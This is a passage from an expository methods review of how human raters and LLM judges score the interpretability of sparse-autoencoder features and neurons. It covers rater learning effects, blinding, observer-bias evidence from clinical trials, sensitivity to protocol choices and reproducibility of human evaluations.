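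Showing each feature only once per rater prevents raters from learning about that feature across trials. In their 2023 comparison of nine image networks, Zimmermann and colleagues never showed a rater the same unit twice. They also barred people from returning, to avoid learning effects, and discarded 10,570 responses only because some workers had taken part again. Raters could still learn the task over their 40 main trials, especially because they received feedback, and could use one unit to understand a similar one.

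This design requires many people to score single units precisely. The 2023 study needed 63 people for each network and kind of image, whereas two raters would give each feature only two trials.

### Measuring carryover

Nobody appears to have published how raters' accuracy on an SAE feature changes from one encounter to the next, but the responses from the intruder study could probably provide a first estimate. With 105 features and 15 trials each, there would be 315 responses from the first three encounters and 1,260 from later ones. Given the trial variance of 0.18 estimated earlier, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two groups is about 2.7 points. A 20-point improvement like the one in the example would be unmistakable, and the data would have about an 80% chance of revealing an improvement of 7 or 8 points.

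The analysis has to compare each feature with itself, because only features with many trials have a twentieth encounter. A suitable model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_i + \rho_r + \lambda \ln k + \tau s$$

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, θᵢ is how easy feature *i* is, ρᵣ is rater *r*'s skill, *k* is the encounter number, and *s* is the trial's position in the session. The coefficient λ measures learning about features, and τ measures the net effect of practice with the task and fatigue. Setting *k* to 1 estimates how well the rater would do without earlier encounters, which is the fairest figure to compare with a model that has no memory.

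Shuffling makes λ and τ hard to separate. If every feature has 15 trials in random order, the *k*th encounter comes on average *k*/16 of the way through the session, so first encounters are mostly early and last encounters mostly late. A fixed order causes a similar problem. *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025) reports no reliable change in accuracy over the session, but all eight participants saw the images in the same order. Harder images towards the end could have hidden an improvement, and the researchers rightly decline to interpret the result.

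Existing data on image networks can answer only part of the question. The dataset *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) contains more than 120,000 responses, each with a confidence score and a reaction time, from a comparison of nine networks. No rater saw a unit twice in a session, so the dataset is unsuitable for measuring how people learn a unit. Borowski and colleagues also released their data, in which raters did see the same units again. One could compare the synthetic-image scores of the five people who saw natural images first with those of the other five. But individual scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 9 points either way.

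A new experiment could measure transfer by varying only what comes first. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) used this design with 354 people, who checked an image model's answers in two sessions. The model was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate in the first session, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. In an SAE study, one group could start with features from the SAE they will judge later, and another with features from a different SAE. To separate learning about features from practice, researchers could hold back half the features until the middle of the session. Raters would then judge new and familiar features in the same part of the session, with equal practice and fatigue.

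## What happens when raters know which condition they are judging?

Raters who know which condition they are judging often expect a certain result, and that expectation can change what they record. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment in which students ran rats through a maze. Students who believed their rats were bred to solve mazes well recorded better performances than students who believed theirs were bred to solve them poorly, although both groups had ordinary rats. Researchers can usually avoid this problem by hiding which condition each item comes from.

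Some of those rats may really have done better, for instance if hopeful students handled them more gently. A unit in a network can't react to the person judging it, so expectations in interpretability research can affect only the rater's judgement and the choices researchers make with the data.

### How expectation enters a judgement

Suppose a researcher judges 100 features from her own new SAE and 100 from an older one, and the two SAEs are equally interpretable. If she knows which SAE each feature came from, she may set a lower cut-off for the new one. If half the features of each SAE would pass her usual cut-off, lowering it by a quarter of a standard deviation for the new SAE raises that SAE's pass rate to Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%.

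She may also search longer for a pattern in features she expects to make sense. If she has a 30% chance of noticing a real pattern in each minute of looking, she finds it 30% of the time when she gives up after one minute and 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time when she looks for three. Checking the features she accepted wouldn't reveal this bias, because the patterns she found are real and her errors are the ones she missed in the older SAE.

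Selective rechecking can also bias a comparison. Suppose a rater wrongly accepts five features from each of two SAEs and wrongly rejects five from each. Disappointed by the new SAE's score, she rechecks only its rejected features and corrects those five mistakes. Each correction is right, but the new SAE unfairly gains five features on the other because its five wrong acceptances still count. Holman and colleagues add that researchers who know the groups can drop inconvenient data, or stop collecting data once the result looks good. Blinding should therefore last until the ratings are final.

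*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour research, lists four circumstances that make observations prone to bias: a poorly defined variable, a subject that is hard to perceive, a subjective assessment, and an observer with an interest in the result. All four apply when an author rates the interpretability of her own features. Even in intruder detection, a rater who knows the condition may try harder on the favoured SAE.

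### Hiding the label and hiding the condition

Hiding the method's name may not be enough to blind raters. *Rigor Me This*, a set of criteria for laboratory studies, mentions solutions with a recognisable colour or smell, which let an experimenter identify the treatment without a label. It asks researchers to disclose such cases.

Displays of units can also reveal which condition a rater is judging. In Bricken and colleagues' study, an average of 88% of a feature's activations on random text were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's, so a display that shades every active word will tend to have much more shading for neurons. Layout can reveal the condition too, for example if one method produces descriptions as short phrases and another produces full sentences. Content can have the same effect, because a researcher who sees Korean text and HTTP requests in one set of examples will suspect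 a neuron.

Some of these clues are more harmful than others. A rater who guesses "neuron" because the examples have nothing in common is using the same evidence the rating depends on, so the guess may exaggerate a real difference but is unlikely to create one. Guessing from the amount of shading, however, could lead a rater to give different scores to two equally clear units.

Researchers can remove many clues about the condition by showing the same number of equally long examples for each unit and putting all descriptions in one format. Hiding how often a unit is active is harder to justify, because raters may need that information to judge whether the unit is specific to one concept. Some conditions will therefore remain recognisable. *EthoCRED*, a framework for evaluating studies of how pollutants affect animal behaviour, reasonably doesn't treat a study as unreliable just because its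 blinding is incomplete.

### Features against neurons

In Bricken and colleagues' comparison of features and neurons, the blinded rater, Adam Jermyn, had also helped write the rubric. The researchers divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the unit and scored intervals separately against it. He gave up to 3 points for confidence, 5 for how well the strongly activating words fitted, 3 for how well the effects on the model's output fitted, and 3 for how specific the interpretation was.

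The maximum was therefore 14, so the medians of 12 for features and 0 for neurons lie near opposite ends of the scale.

On this scale, differences in effort could matter more than leniency. A rater who gives up on a neuron scores it 0, when a longer search might have revealed a weak pattern worth 5 points. If Jermyn recognised neurons from their shading and spent less time on them, some of the zeros may be too low.

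The rater's expectations are still very unlikely to explain the whole gap between features and neurons. For that, the typical neuron would need a clear and specific meaning that he had missed. Features also scored higher on a separate test with an answer key, in which Claude used its own descriptions of units to predict which words each unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Features are clearly easier to interpret than neurons in this model, though the exact size of the gap depends on one person's ratings.

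### Gated SAEs against ordinary ones

Blinding matters more when the conditions are similar. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced a new type of SAE. An ordinary SAE uses the same calculation to determine whether a feature is active and how strongly, and the penalty that keeps most features off also makes the active ones too weak. A Gated SAE separates the two and applies the penalty only to the first. With half as many active features, it reconstructed the model's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but the researchers also needed to know whether its features were as easy to understand.

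The study tested SAEs from several layers of two language models. Within each layer, it used three sites, which were the attention output, the output of the MLP (the part that processes each word separately), and the residual stream, a running total to which both parts add. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters saw the features in random order and were not told the type of SAE. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could find one and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

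Each rater judged equal numbers of Gated and ordinary features from every combination of layer and site. The researchers could therefore compare the features in 171 pairs, each matched by rater, layer and site. Pairing cancels out differences in raters' strictness, which was useful because the study found some evidence that their judgements differed.

The table counts "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Positive differences favour Gated SAEs.

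| Features compared | Pairs | Average difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 |
| MLP output | 57 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 |
| Attention output | 57 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| Residual stream | 57 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 |

The overall result falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.060 in a one-sided test), and the results for each model alone are weaker (*p* = 0.15 for Pythia and 0.13 for Gemma). Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated features are at least comparable to ordinary ones, which is fair because the interval barely extends to values where they would be worse. The advantage at the MLP output (*p* = 0.003) would remain significant after correcting for testing three sites, so it deserves a follow-up. Detecting an overall advantage of 0.13 with 80% power would take about 500 pairs.

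A small bias could have changed this conclusion. If raters had known which features were Gated and rated 17 of those 171 one step higher, the overall difference would have grown from 0.13 to 0.23, almost three times its standard error of about 0.08. The study would have appeared to show that Gated features were more interpretable.

According to a footnote, raters judged the Gemma attention features (64 of the 192 Gemma features) separately because of a debugging problem, so they knew which site these features came from. This lapse in blinding weakens comparisons between sites, because raters may have had different expectations of attention features or been more tired in that session. It has little effect on the main comparison, because raters still didn't know which of these features were Gated, and every pair came from a single site.

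The display might have revealed the type of SAE. A Gated SAE can keep a feature off until its signal passes a threshold, while ordinary SAEs tend to have many weakly active features. An expert who saw a chart of activation strengths might recognise the difference. Researchers can check for this by asking raters to guess the type after each rating. With 342 guesses, random guessing would nearly always give between 45% and 55% correct. A higher figure would not by itself show that the display revealed the type, since raters might guess correctly just because one type really is clearer.

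### What blinding changed in other fields

Medicine has the best evidence on how much blinding matters, because some clinical trials had both blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

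They measured each treatment's effect as an odds ratio, the odds of failure in the treatment group divided by the odds in the control group. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. A result below 1 means unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The combined figure was 0.64, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by an average of 36%.

A bias of this size could double one SAE's lead over another. Suppose a blinded rater accepts 60 of 100 features from a new SAE and 50 of 100 from an old one, an odds ratio of (60/40) / (50/50) = 1.5. The same bias would raise the ratio to 1.5 / 0.64 ≈ 2.3. With acceptances from the old SAE still at 50, that corresponds to 70 from the new one, so the lead would grow from 10 points to 20.

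Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors, by 35% in the treatment groups and 18% in the control groups. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the assessments of only about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. High agreement between a blinded and an unblinded rater is therefore weak evidence that a comparison is unbiased, because a few disagreements can change the result if most of them favour the same side.

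A 2013 study by the same group covered outcomes measured on scales. The review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors shifted the results by 0.23 standard deviations in favour of the treatment. Holman and colleagues cite an exaggeration of 68%. The two figures are consistent if the blinded effect was about a third of a standard deviation.

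Holman and colleagues compared 83 pairs of evolutionary biology studies that asked similar questions, one blinded and one not. The unblinded study had the larger effect in 53 pairs, and effects in the unblinded studies were about 27% larger on average. The unblinded studies also tended to be smaller, and small studies often get published only when they find large effects, so blinding may not explain the whole difference.

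Holman and colleagues searched thousands of life-science papers by computer and found no clear relation between blinding and exact *p*-values, but unblinded papers had a higher share of significant results. They estimate the difference at 1.2 extra significant results per paper, which is probably far too high. They treat a coefficient of 0.12 as a difference in proportions, but the model's intercept is 1.29, which can't be a proportion. If the coefficient is a difference in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model, it amounts to about 2 percentage points, or 0.2 results per paper.

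The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), which compared blinded and unblinded trials in 142 meta-analyses, each combining trials on the same medical question. It found no average effect of blinding patients, healthcare staff or assessors. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* also found no effect of blinding assessors, even for subjective outcomes. However, researchers usually hope to find benefits rather than harms, so assessors of harms may have had different expectations.

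| Evidence on unblinded assessment | What it compared | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Same patients, 21 trials | Ratio of odds ratios 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| The 2013 study of scales | Same patients | 0.23 standard deviations towards the treatment | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Holman and colleagues | 83 pairs of similar studies | Effect size larger by 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.55 |
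| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials, 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes | Ratio of odds ratios 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* | Different trials, 858 in all | Ratio of odds ratios 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.07 |

### Why the medical studies disagree

A comparison within one trial keeps the patients and the treatment the same. In a comparison between trials, the unblinded trials may have tested weaker doses or treated sicker patients, which could hide a bias or create a false one. Moustgaard and colleagues also had to count trials with unclear blinding status as unblinded. Some of those were probably blinded, and including them would pull the estimated effect of blinding towards zero.

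Comparisons within trials have a different weakness, which is that the trials may not be typical. Researchers may use two kinds of assessor because they already suspect a bias. Most of the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied tested surgery or other procedures. The ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using the average to correct any single trial. Assessors in some trials may have been neutral or expected the new treatment to do worse.

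The results of Hróbjartsson and colleagues and of Moustgaard and colleagues also conflict less than they seem to. Their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would fit both. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, found moderate-certainty evidence from within trials, and low-certainty evidence from between trials, that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend that researchers blind their trials.

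### What carries over to interpretability ratings

The comparisons within trials are the closer match, because a researcher can show the same feature to a blinded and an unblinded rater. Interpretability ratings also resemble the medical outcomes that depend most on judgement. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

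The size of the bias is much harder to generalise from clinical trials to interpretability ratings. An author rating her own SAE usually has a stake in the result, while a doctor assessing a wound may have no stake in the treatment, which suggests a larger bias in interpretability. But Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no significant link between the bias and how involved assessors were in the trial. A bias of 10 percentage points in favour of the preferred method is a reasonable possibility to plan for, but not an estimate. It would not eliminate the gap between features and neurons, but it could easily reverse a comparison of two similar SAEs.

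Researchers could test for the effect of expectation directly by attaching the labels "new method" and "old method" to features at random, much as the maze experiment did with rats. Any average difference in ratings between the labels would then come from expectation or chance. With as many features and as much variation as in the Gated SAE study, this test would have 80% power to detect a label effect of 0.22 points, equivalent to raising the rating of about one feature in five by one step. Researchers would have to tell the raters about the false labels afterwards.

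Blinding takes little effort even in medicine. Hróbjartsson and colleagues call it a minor procedure compared with setting up a trial. They cite a study in which researchers digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant from surgeons. They also blinded their own work by blanking out the results in copies of trial reports before colleagues scored how subjective each outcome was.

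Blinding raters should be even easier when software generates the display. A short script can give each feature a random code, shuffle the order and store the key in a separate file until the ratings are final. Yet only four of the eleven studies compared earlier clearly hid the information most likely to bias their raters. As the problem with the Gemma features shows, the script can fail, so someone who won't be rating should check a few finished displays before the study begins.

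## How far do choices of protocol change the conclusions?

A study's protocol is the set of rules researchers follow when running it. These rules cover blinding, which examples raters see and for how long, what raters know beforehand, and what researchers compare the result with. Two careful teams could reasonably choose different rules.

A different protocol can change a score, such as people's average accuracy, or a ranking, such as which of two SAEs is clearer. It can also change a verdict, such as "the model does this better than people". A harder task that lowers human accuracy equally on every SAE doesn't change their ranking, but it can move a model from just below human accuracy to above it.

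### Four ways of viewing the same image

In November 2026, researchers at the California Institute of Technology released *HumanVQA*, a set of human baselines for AI models that answer questions about images. They took 960 questions from ten published tests, reduced each to two possible answers, and varied how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first.

| Viewing condition | Time with the image | Question first appears | Human accuracy |
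|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | As long as the person likes | After the image | 75.8% |
| Guided search | As long as the person likes | Before the image | 81.0% |

The study's 153 participants completed 35,136 trials. The table reports the accuracies of the 100 who worked online and answered 240 questions each. Another 20 did the same task in a laboratory, and 33 answered a subset of the questions with all the original answer options. Every question appeared in all four conditions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the results.

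Human accuracy was 14 points higher in guided search than after a glimpse (95% interval 12.5 to 15.6). The gap ranged from about 7 points on the least affected test to 24 on RealWorldQA. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse, and 6 beat people in guided search. The viewing condition therefore determined whether the other 7 of those 13 outperformed people, even though the models' answers were the same in both comparisons.

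An 80-millisecond glimpse is too short for most people to move their eyes, and few researchers would choose it for a general human baseline. The change in seven verdicts therefore probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary differences between protocols. Comparing the two conditions without a time limit is more realistic. Reading the question first added 5.2 points there, which could still change the verdict for a model close to human accuracy.

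Other choices changed the conclusions less. Widening the images from 2.5 to 6.7 inches raised accuracy by only 2.7 points. Restoring the original answer options (up to five) lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points but had little effect on the comparison between viewing conditions. Accuracy was 16.7 points higher with guided search than with a glimpse, compared with 14.4 points higher on the same questions with two options.

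Three of the ten tests had a published human score. In all four conditions, participants in *HumanVQA* did best on Winoground, then MMVP, then V\*. The published scores are in the opposite order, with 98.95% for V\*, 95.7% for MMVP and 89.5% for Winoground. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the published ones cover the full tests with their original formats and scoring. But the display may have affected which test looked hardest for people, since V\* depends on small details in large images and participants couldn't enlarge the images. Even in guided search, they scored only 60.6% on V\*.

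Readers usually can't check for such differences. The researchers audited 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one gave the screen resolution. Some of these baselines may have been carefully controlled, but nobody could repeat them from the reports.

Human accuracy in interpretability studies can shift by similar amounts. It fell by 18 points when Borowski and colleagues showed people a single natural reference image instead of the full display. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder study, it was 14 points higher on the strongest activations than overall. Testing people on one kind of material and a language model on another could therefore make either look better at interpreting features.

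### Which examples the scorer receives

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues published a test of how much autointerpretability scores depend on the procedure that produces them. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 features per experiment, and varied one choice at a time:

- the text corpus, which was the Pile (a mixed collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code
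- the draw, meaning which ten of a feature's 100 most strongly activating texts the describing model saw, with five random draws
- the explainer, the language model that wrote the description, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description

They calculated simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. Purity measures whether the texts that most activate a feature are the ones that express the described concept.

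To measure stability, they used the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here σ²_between is the variance that comes from lasting differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's scores when the procedure changes. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score from one draw to the next, and about 0 if two scores for the same feature are no closer together than scores for two different features. It is the reliability of a single measurement, so it corresponds to the earlier reliability formula with *n* = 1. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values of at least 0.75 as good and those below 0.5 as poor.

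The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Text corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |

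Rewording a description hardly changed its simulation or detection score, but changing the examples changed nearly everything. For one feature, all five draws of examples led to almost identical descriptions and a detection score of 0.65, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The descriptions can't have caused the swings in the simulation score, so van der Ben and colleagues attribute them to the texts used for scoring.

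Rankings of features were just as unstable when the corpus changed. On Apertus, about nine of the ten features with the highest simulation scores stayed in the top ten after rewording. Between the Pile and C4, the top tens overlapped no more than chance would predict. A low ICC across corpora isn't always a fault, because a feature for Python code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 both contain a broad range of general text, so specialised features are unlikely to explain why the top tens overlapped so little.

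Averaging over more draws would improve reliability. By the earlier formula, a detection score with an ICC of 0.18 must be averaged over about 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75.

### Did the procedure matter more than the SAE?

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE architectures and divided the variance in scores among architecture and four choices of procedure. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance, the corpus for 38% and architecture for 2%. Architecture's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%. Some percentages differ between the paper's text and its table, but in both, the four choices of procedure together accounted for more of the variance than architecture did for every score.

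This comparison is tilted towards attributing variance to the procedure rather than to architecture. Average simulation scores varied much less across corpora (0.57 to 0.71) than across draws (−0.12 to 0.52), yet the corpus and the draw account for similar shares of the variance. These shares must therefore include changes in individual features' scores, many of which cancel out in an average over 200 features. Architecture's share can't include such changes, because different SAEs have no matching features to compare. The result is strong evidence against trusting a single feature's score, but weaker evidence that an SAE's average score is unreliable.

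Across the five draws on Pythia, average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but average simulation scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the averages as stable, which is true only of detection. If each feature's draw were an independent source of error, the average over 239 features would vary by only about 0.02. The much wider range for simulation suggests that something affected all the features at once, such as a change in the texts used for scoring. The best and worst draws differed by 0.64, more than two standard deviations, while the largest difference between architectures on that score was 0.44. A researcher who scored two SAEs on different draws could easily mistake the difference between draws for a difference between SAEs.

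The shared shift explains only part of the instability. Even if every feature had kept its rank, a shift of that size would have limited the ICC to about 0.56. The actual ICC was about zero, so the ranking must also have changed.

The experiments covered one layer of each model and used a single scoring model, Gemini Flash. Van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that the same shares would hold elsewhere.

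### What carries over to human raters

People also judge a feature from whichever examples the researcher draws. A rater who sees "cello", "oboe" and "trumpet" has an easier job than one who sees "organ", "horn" and "bass", even if all six come from the same feature. The choice of examples is therefore a source of error in human studies too, although nobody has measured its size there.

The random choice of examples matters most when each feature has only one display, because all raters' judgments then depend on the same selection, however closely they agree. In the intruder study, each trial on a feature used new snippets, so the earlier calculations of trial noise already include this variation.

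The effects of the explainer and the wording carry over only to studies in which people work from descriptions, and perhaps not even to those. The low ICCs for fuzzing under rewording may be specific to the scoring model. People could be less sensitive to a paraphrase, or more sensitive if it used a technical term they didn't know.

The percentages don't apply to other studies because they depend on how much the features differ, how many texts each score uses, and which alternatives the researchers chose. Replacing Wikipedia with computer code is also a larger change than most human studies would make.

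### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The choice of corpus can change a feature's apparent meaning as well as its score. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in BERT's last layer by looking at the sentences in each of four datasets that activated them most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

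Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from a neuron, a random direction in the network's activation space, or a random sample of sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random samples. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, so any one dataset would have supported a confident but incomplete label.

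More surprisingly, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets for random directions, slightly more than for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together and that each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be near each other and alike. The pattern an annotator finds in a neuron's top ten sentences is real, but it may not be what the neuron responds to in general.

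The average of 2.5 patterns probably comes from a small sample of no more than about ten neurons, because the 25 sets for neurons were spread over the four datasets. The annotators also knew which dataset they were looking at, which may have influenced the patterns they named. Neither weakness accounts for the example of neuron 221, whose top sentences differ clearly from one dataset to the next.

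Using varied text may reduce the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next word and argued that they are less prone to this illusion, partly because they should behave consistently in any context. Each set of examples came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. The argument is reasonable, but the paper did not test it on separate datasets, and it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text.

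### High scores from an untrained network

Some protocols lack a comparison that would change the meaning of the result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) added one by training SAEs on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the learned weights with random numbers. They then scored 100 features from each SAE with the usual automated methods.

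For the largest model, fuzzing scores from the trained and random networks overlapped. The method could still produce low scores, since scores fell almost to chance in a control condition where the researchers replaced each input word's representation with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. In the smallest models, trained networks scored more clearly above random ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

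Unlike the trained network's features, those from random networks tended to be active on one word or a few, and they didn't become more complex in later layers. A random network still gives the same word a similar representation each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "the" even if the network was never trained. Such a feature is easy to interpret, so its high score is correct, but the score doesn't show that the SAE found something the network learned.

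Heap and colleagues used a language model as the scorer, so their study doesn't show how people would rate the same features. People would probably also find single-word features clear. If so, a human baseline in which 80% of features were rated interpretable would be weak evidence about learned concepts until someone had also rated features from a random network. This problem affects a comparison between two SAEs trained on the same network less, unless one has more single-word features.

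### What happens when other teams repeat a study

A direct way to test a protocol is to give it to another team. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to have several laboratories repeat human evaluations from language processing. The team found 177 papers, of which 116 were suitable and affordable. Fewer than 5% of those could be repeated from public information alone, so the team wrote to the authors. It received replies for 39% of the papers and enough information to continue with 20 papers. Some authors had changed jobs and no longer had the files.

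The team chose six experiments and found flaws in five of them that made repeating them questionable. They abandoned the original plan and decided to correct and standardise experiments before repeating them. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz) describes the kinds of flaw they found, which include loading the wrong system's outputs, excluding participants without a rule set in advance, and misreporting numbers.

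The later repeats produced very different outcomes. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six experiments, each comparing two or more systems.

| What people judged | Raters per run | Change in scores | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | At most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 6 of 6 |
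| Which paraphrase is closer in meaning | 120 in each repeat | At most 7.4 on a scale from −100 to 100 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 0.6 to 0.9 lower on a five-point scale | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning | 6 | 10 to 44 points lower out of 100 | 6 of 15 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | From 13 points lower to 41 points higher | 1 of 3 |
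| Which of two summaries is better | 4 | Up to 0.24 in average rank | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |

In the readability study, the new raters were stricter with every system but ranked the systems in the same order. In the study of rewritten sentences, the system that the original raters had scored highest came last.

The study of scientific definitions shows that even a large gap may not be reliable on its own. The original two raters agreed on an error in 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's. A new pair found errors in 57% and 54%, so the 51-point gap disappeared. With 300 definitions per system, sampling error in the definitions is only about 3 points, so the change must have come from the raters or their understanding of the task.

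Belz and colleagues also summarise 26 experiments repeated since 2023. They measure reproducibility with a coefficient of variation, which is roughly the standard deviation of the repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, and count values up to about 10 as good. Eleven experiments had between two and six raters in every run. Eight of these scored between 26 and 150, and the other three scored below 10. Those three all came from one study, in which three people used a three-point scale, so a small panel can produce repeatable scores. Of the 14 experiments that Belz and colleagues count as having seven or more raters, 13 scored below 23.

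The number of raters may not be the cause of this pattern. Several experiments with large panels also asked for simple choices between outputs, which tended to repeat better than direct ratings. Both experiments with the worst results asked people to count things. Another repeat, *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), tried to separate some of these causes for ratings of text fluency. The team added a broader range of participants, asked the same people again at a different time, and changed the definition of fluency. They concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that the task may have been ambiguous.

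These experiments concern generated text, and the repeats mainly tested new raters on existing items, so they provide little evidence about how an interpretability result would change with new features. EleutherAI's intruder study did add features, and nearly doubling the sample moved average human accuracy by only one point. That is good evidence that 56 features were enough to estimate the average, but not that other raters or another text corpus would give the same figure.

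The table below sets these results beside earlier ones on panels, blinding and laboratory conditions. "Automated" means that a language model did the scoring.

| Choice | Source | Observed shift | What changed | From interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time and question order | *HumanVQA* | 14 points, up to 24 on one test; 13 or 6 of 20 models above people | Score and verdict | No |
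| Image size | *HumanVQA* | 2.7 points | Score, slightly | No |
| Number of answer options | *HumanVQA* | 16 to 21 points; similar gap between viewing conditions | Score | No |
| Number of reference images | Borowski and colleagues | 91% to 73% with natural images, which stayed ahead of synthetic ones | Score | Yes, people |
| Laboratory or online raters, with partly different units | Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | Natural images 92% to 84%, synthetic 82% to 65% | Score | Yes, people |
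| Draw of examples | van der Ben and colleagues | Average simulation score from −0.12 to 0.52; detection from 0.61 to 0.63 | Simulation average; ranking of features on both scores | Yes, automated |
| Wording of descriptions | van der Ben and colleagues | ICC of 0.82 to 0.93 for simulation and detection | Little | Yes, automated |
| Text corpus | Bolukbasi and colleagues | 2.5 apparent meanings per neuron | Verdict on meaning | Yes, people |
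| Adding a random network as a comparison | Heap and colleagues | Similar scores with and without training in the largest model | Verdict on what the score shows | Yes, automated |
| Repeating a study with new raters | Belz and colleagues | From almost no change to a best system that came last | Sometimes score and ranking | No |
| Experts or crowdworkers | Narayanan | Correlation with an LLM judge 0.55 or 0.04 | Verdict on the judge | No |
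| Unblinded assessors | Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Odds ratio exaggerated by 36% on average | Score | No |
| 105 features instead of 56 | Paulo and Belrose | Human accuracy 65% to 64%; correlation with Claude 0.85 to 0.83 | Almost nothing | Yes, people |

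## Do language-model judges remove the problem?

People can't rate every feature, so researchers often use a small human sample only to justify relying on an LLM judge, which then scores thousands of other features. This removes the shortage of rated features, but errors in the small sample can carry over to all later scores.

### What carries over from the small sample

Suppose people accept 70 of 100 features as interpretable. The judge accepts 80 of them and matches the people's verdict on 86. The researchers then run the judge on 10,000 more features, and it accepts 8,000. The usual 95% interval for that share runs from 79.2% to 80.8%, but people would probably have accepted only about 70%. The interval is narrow because it accounts only for the random choice of the 10,000 features, not for the difference between the judge and the people, which the researchers can estimate only from the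 first 100.

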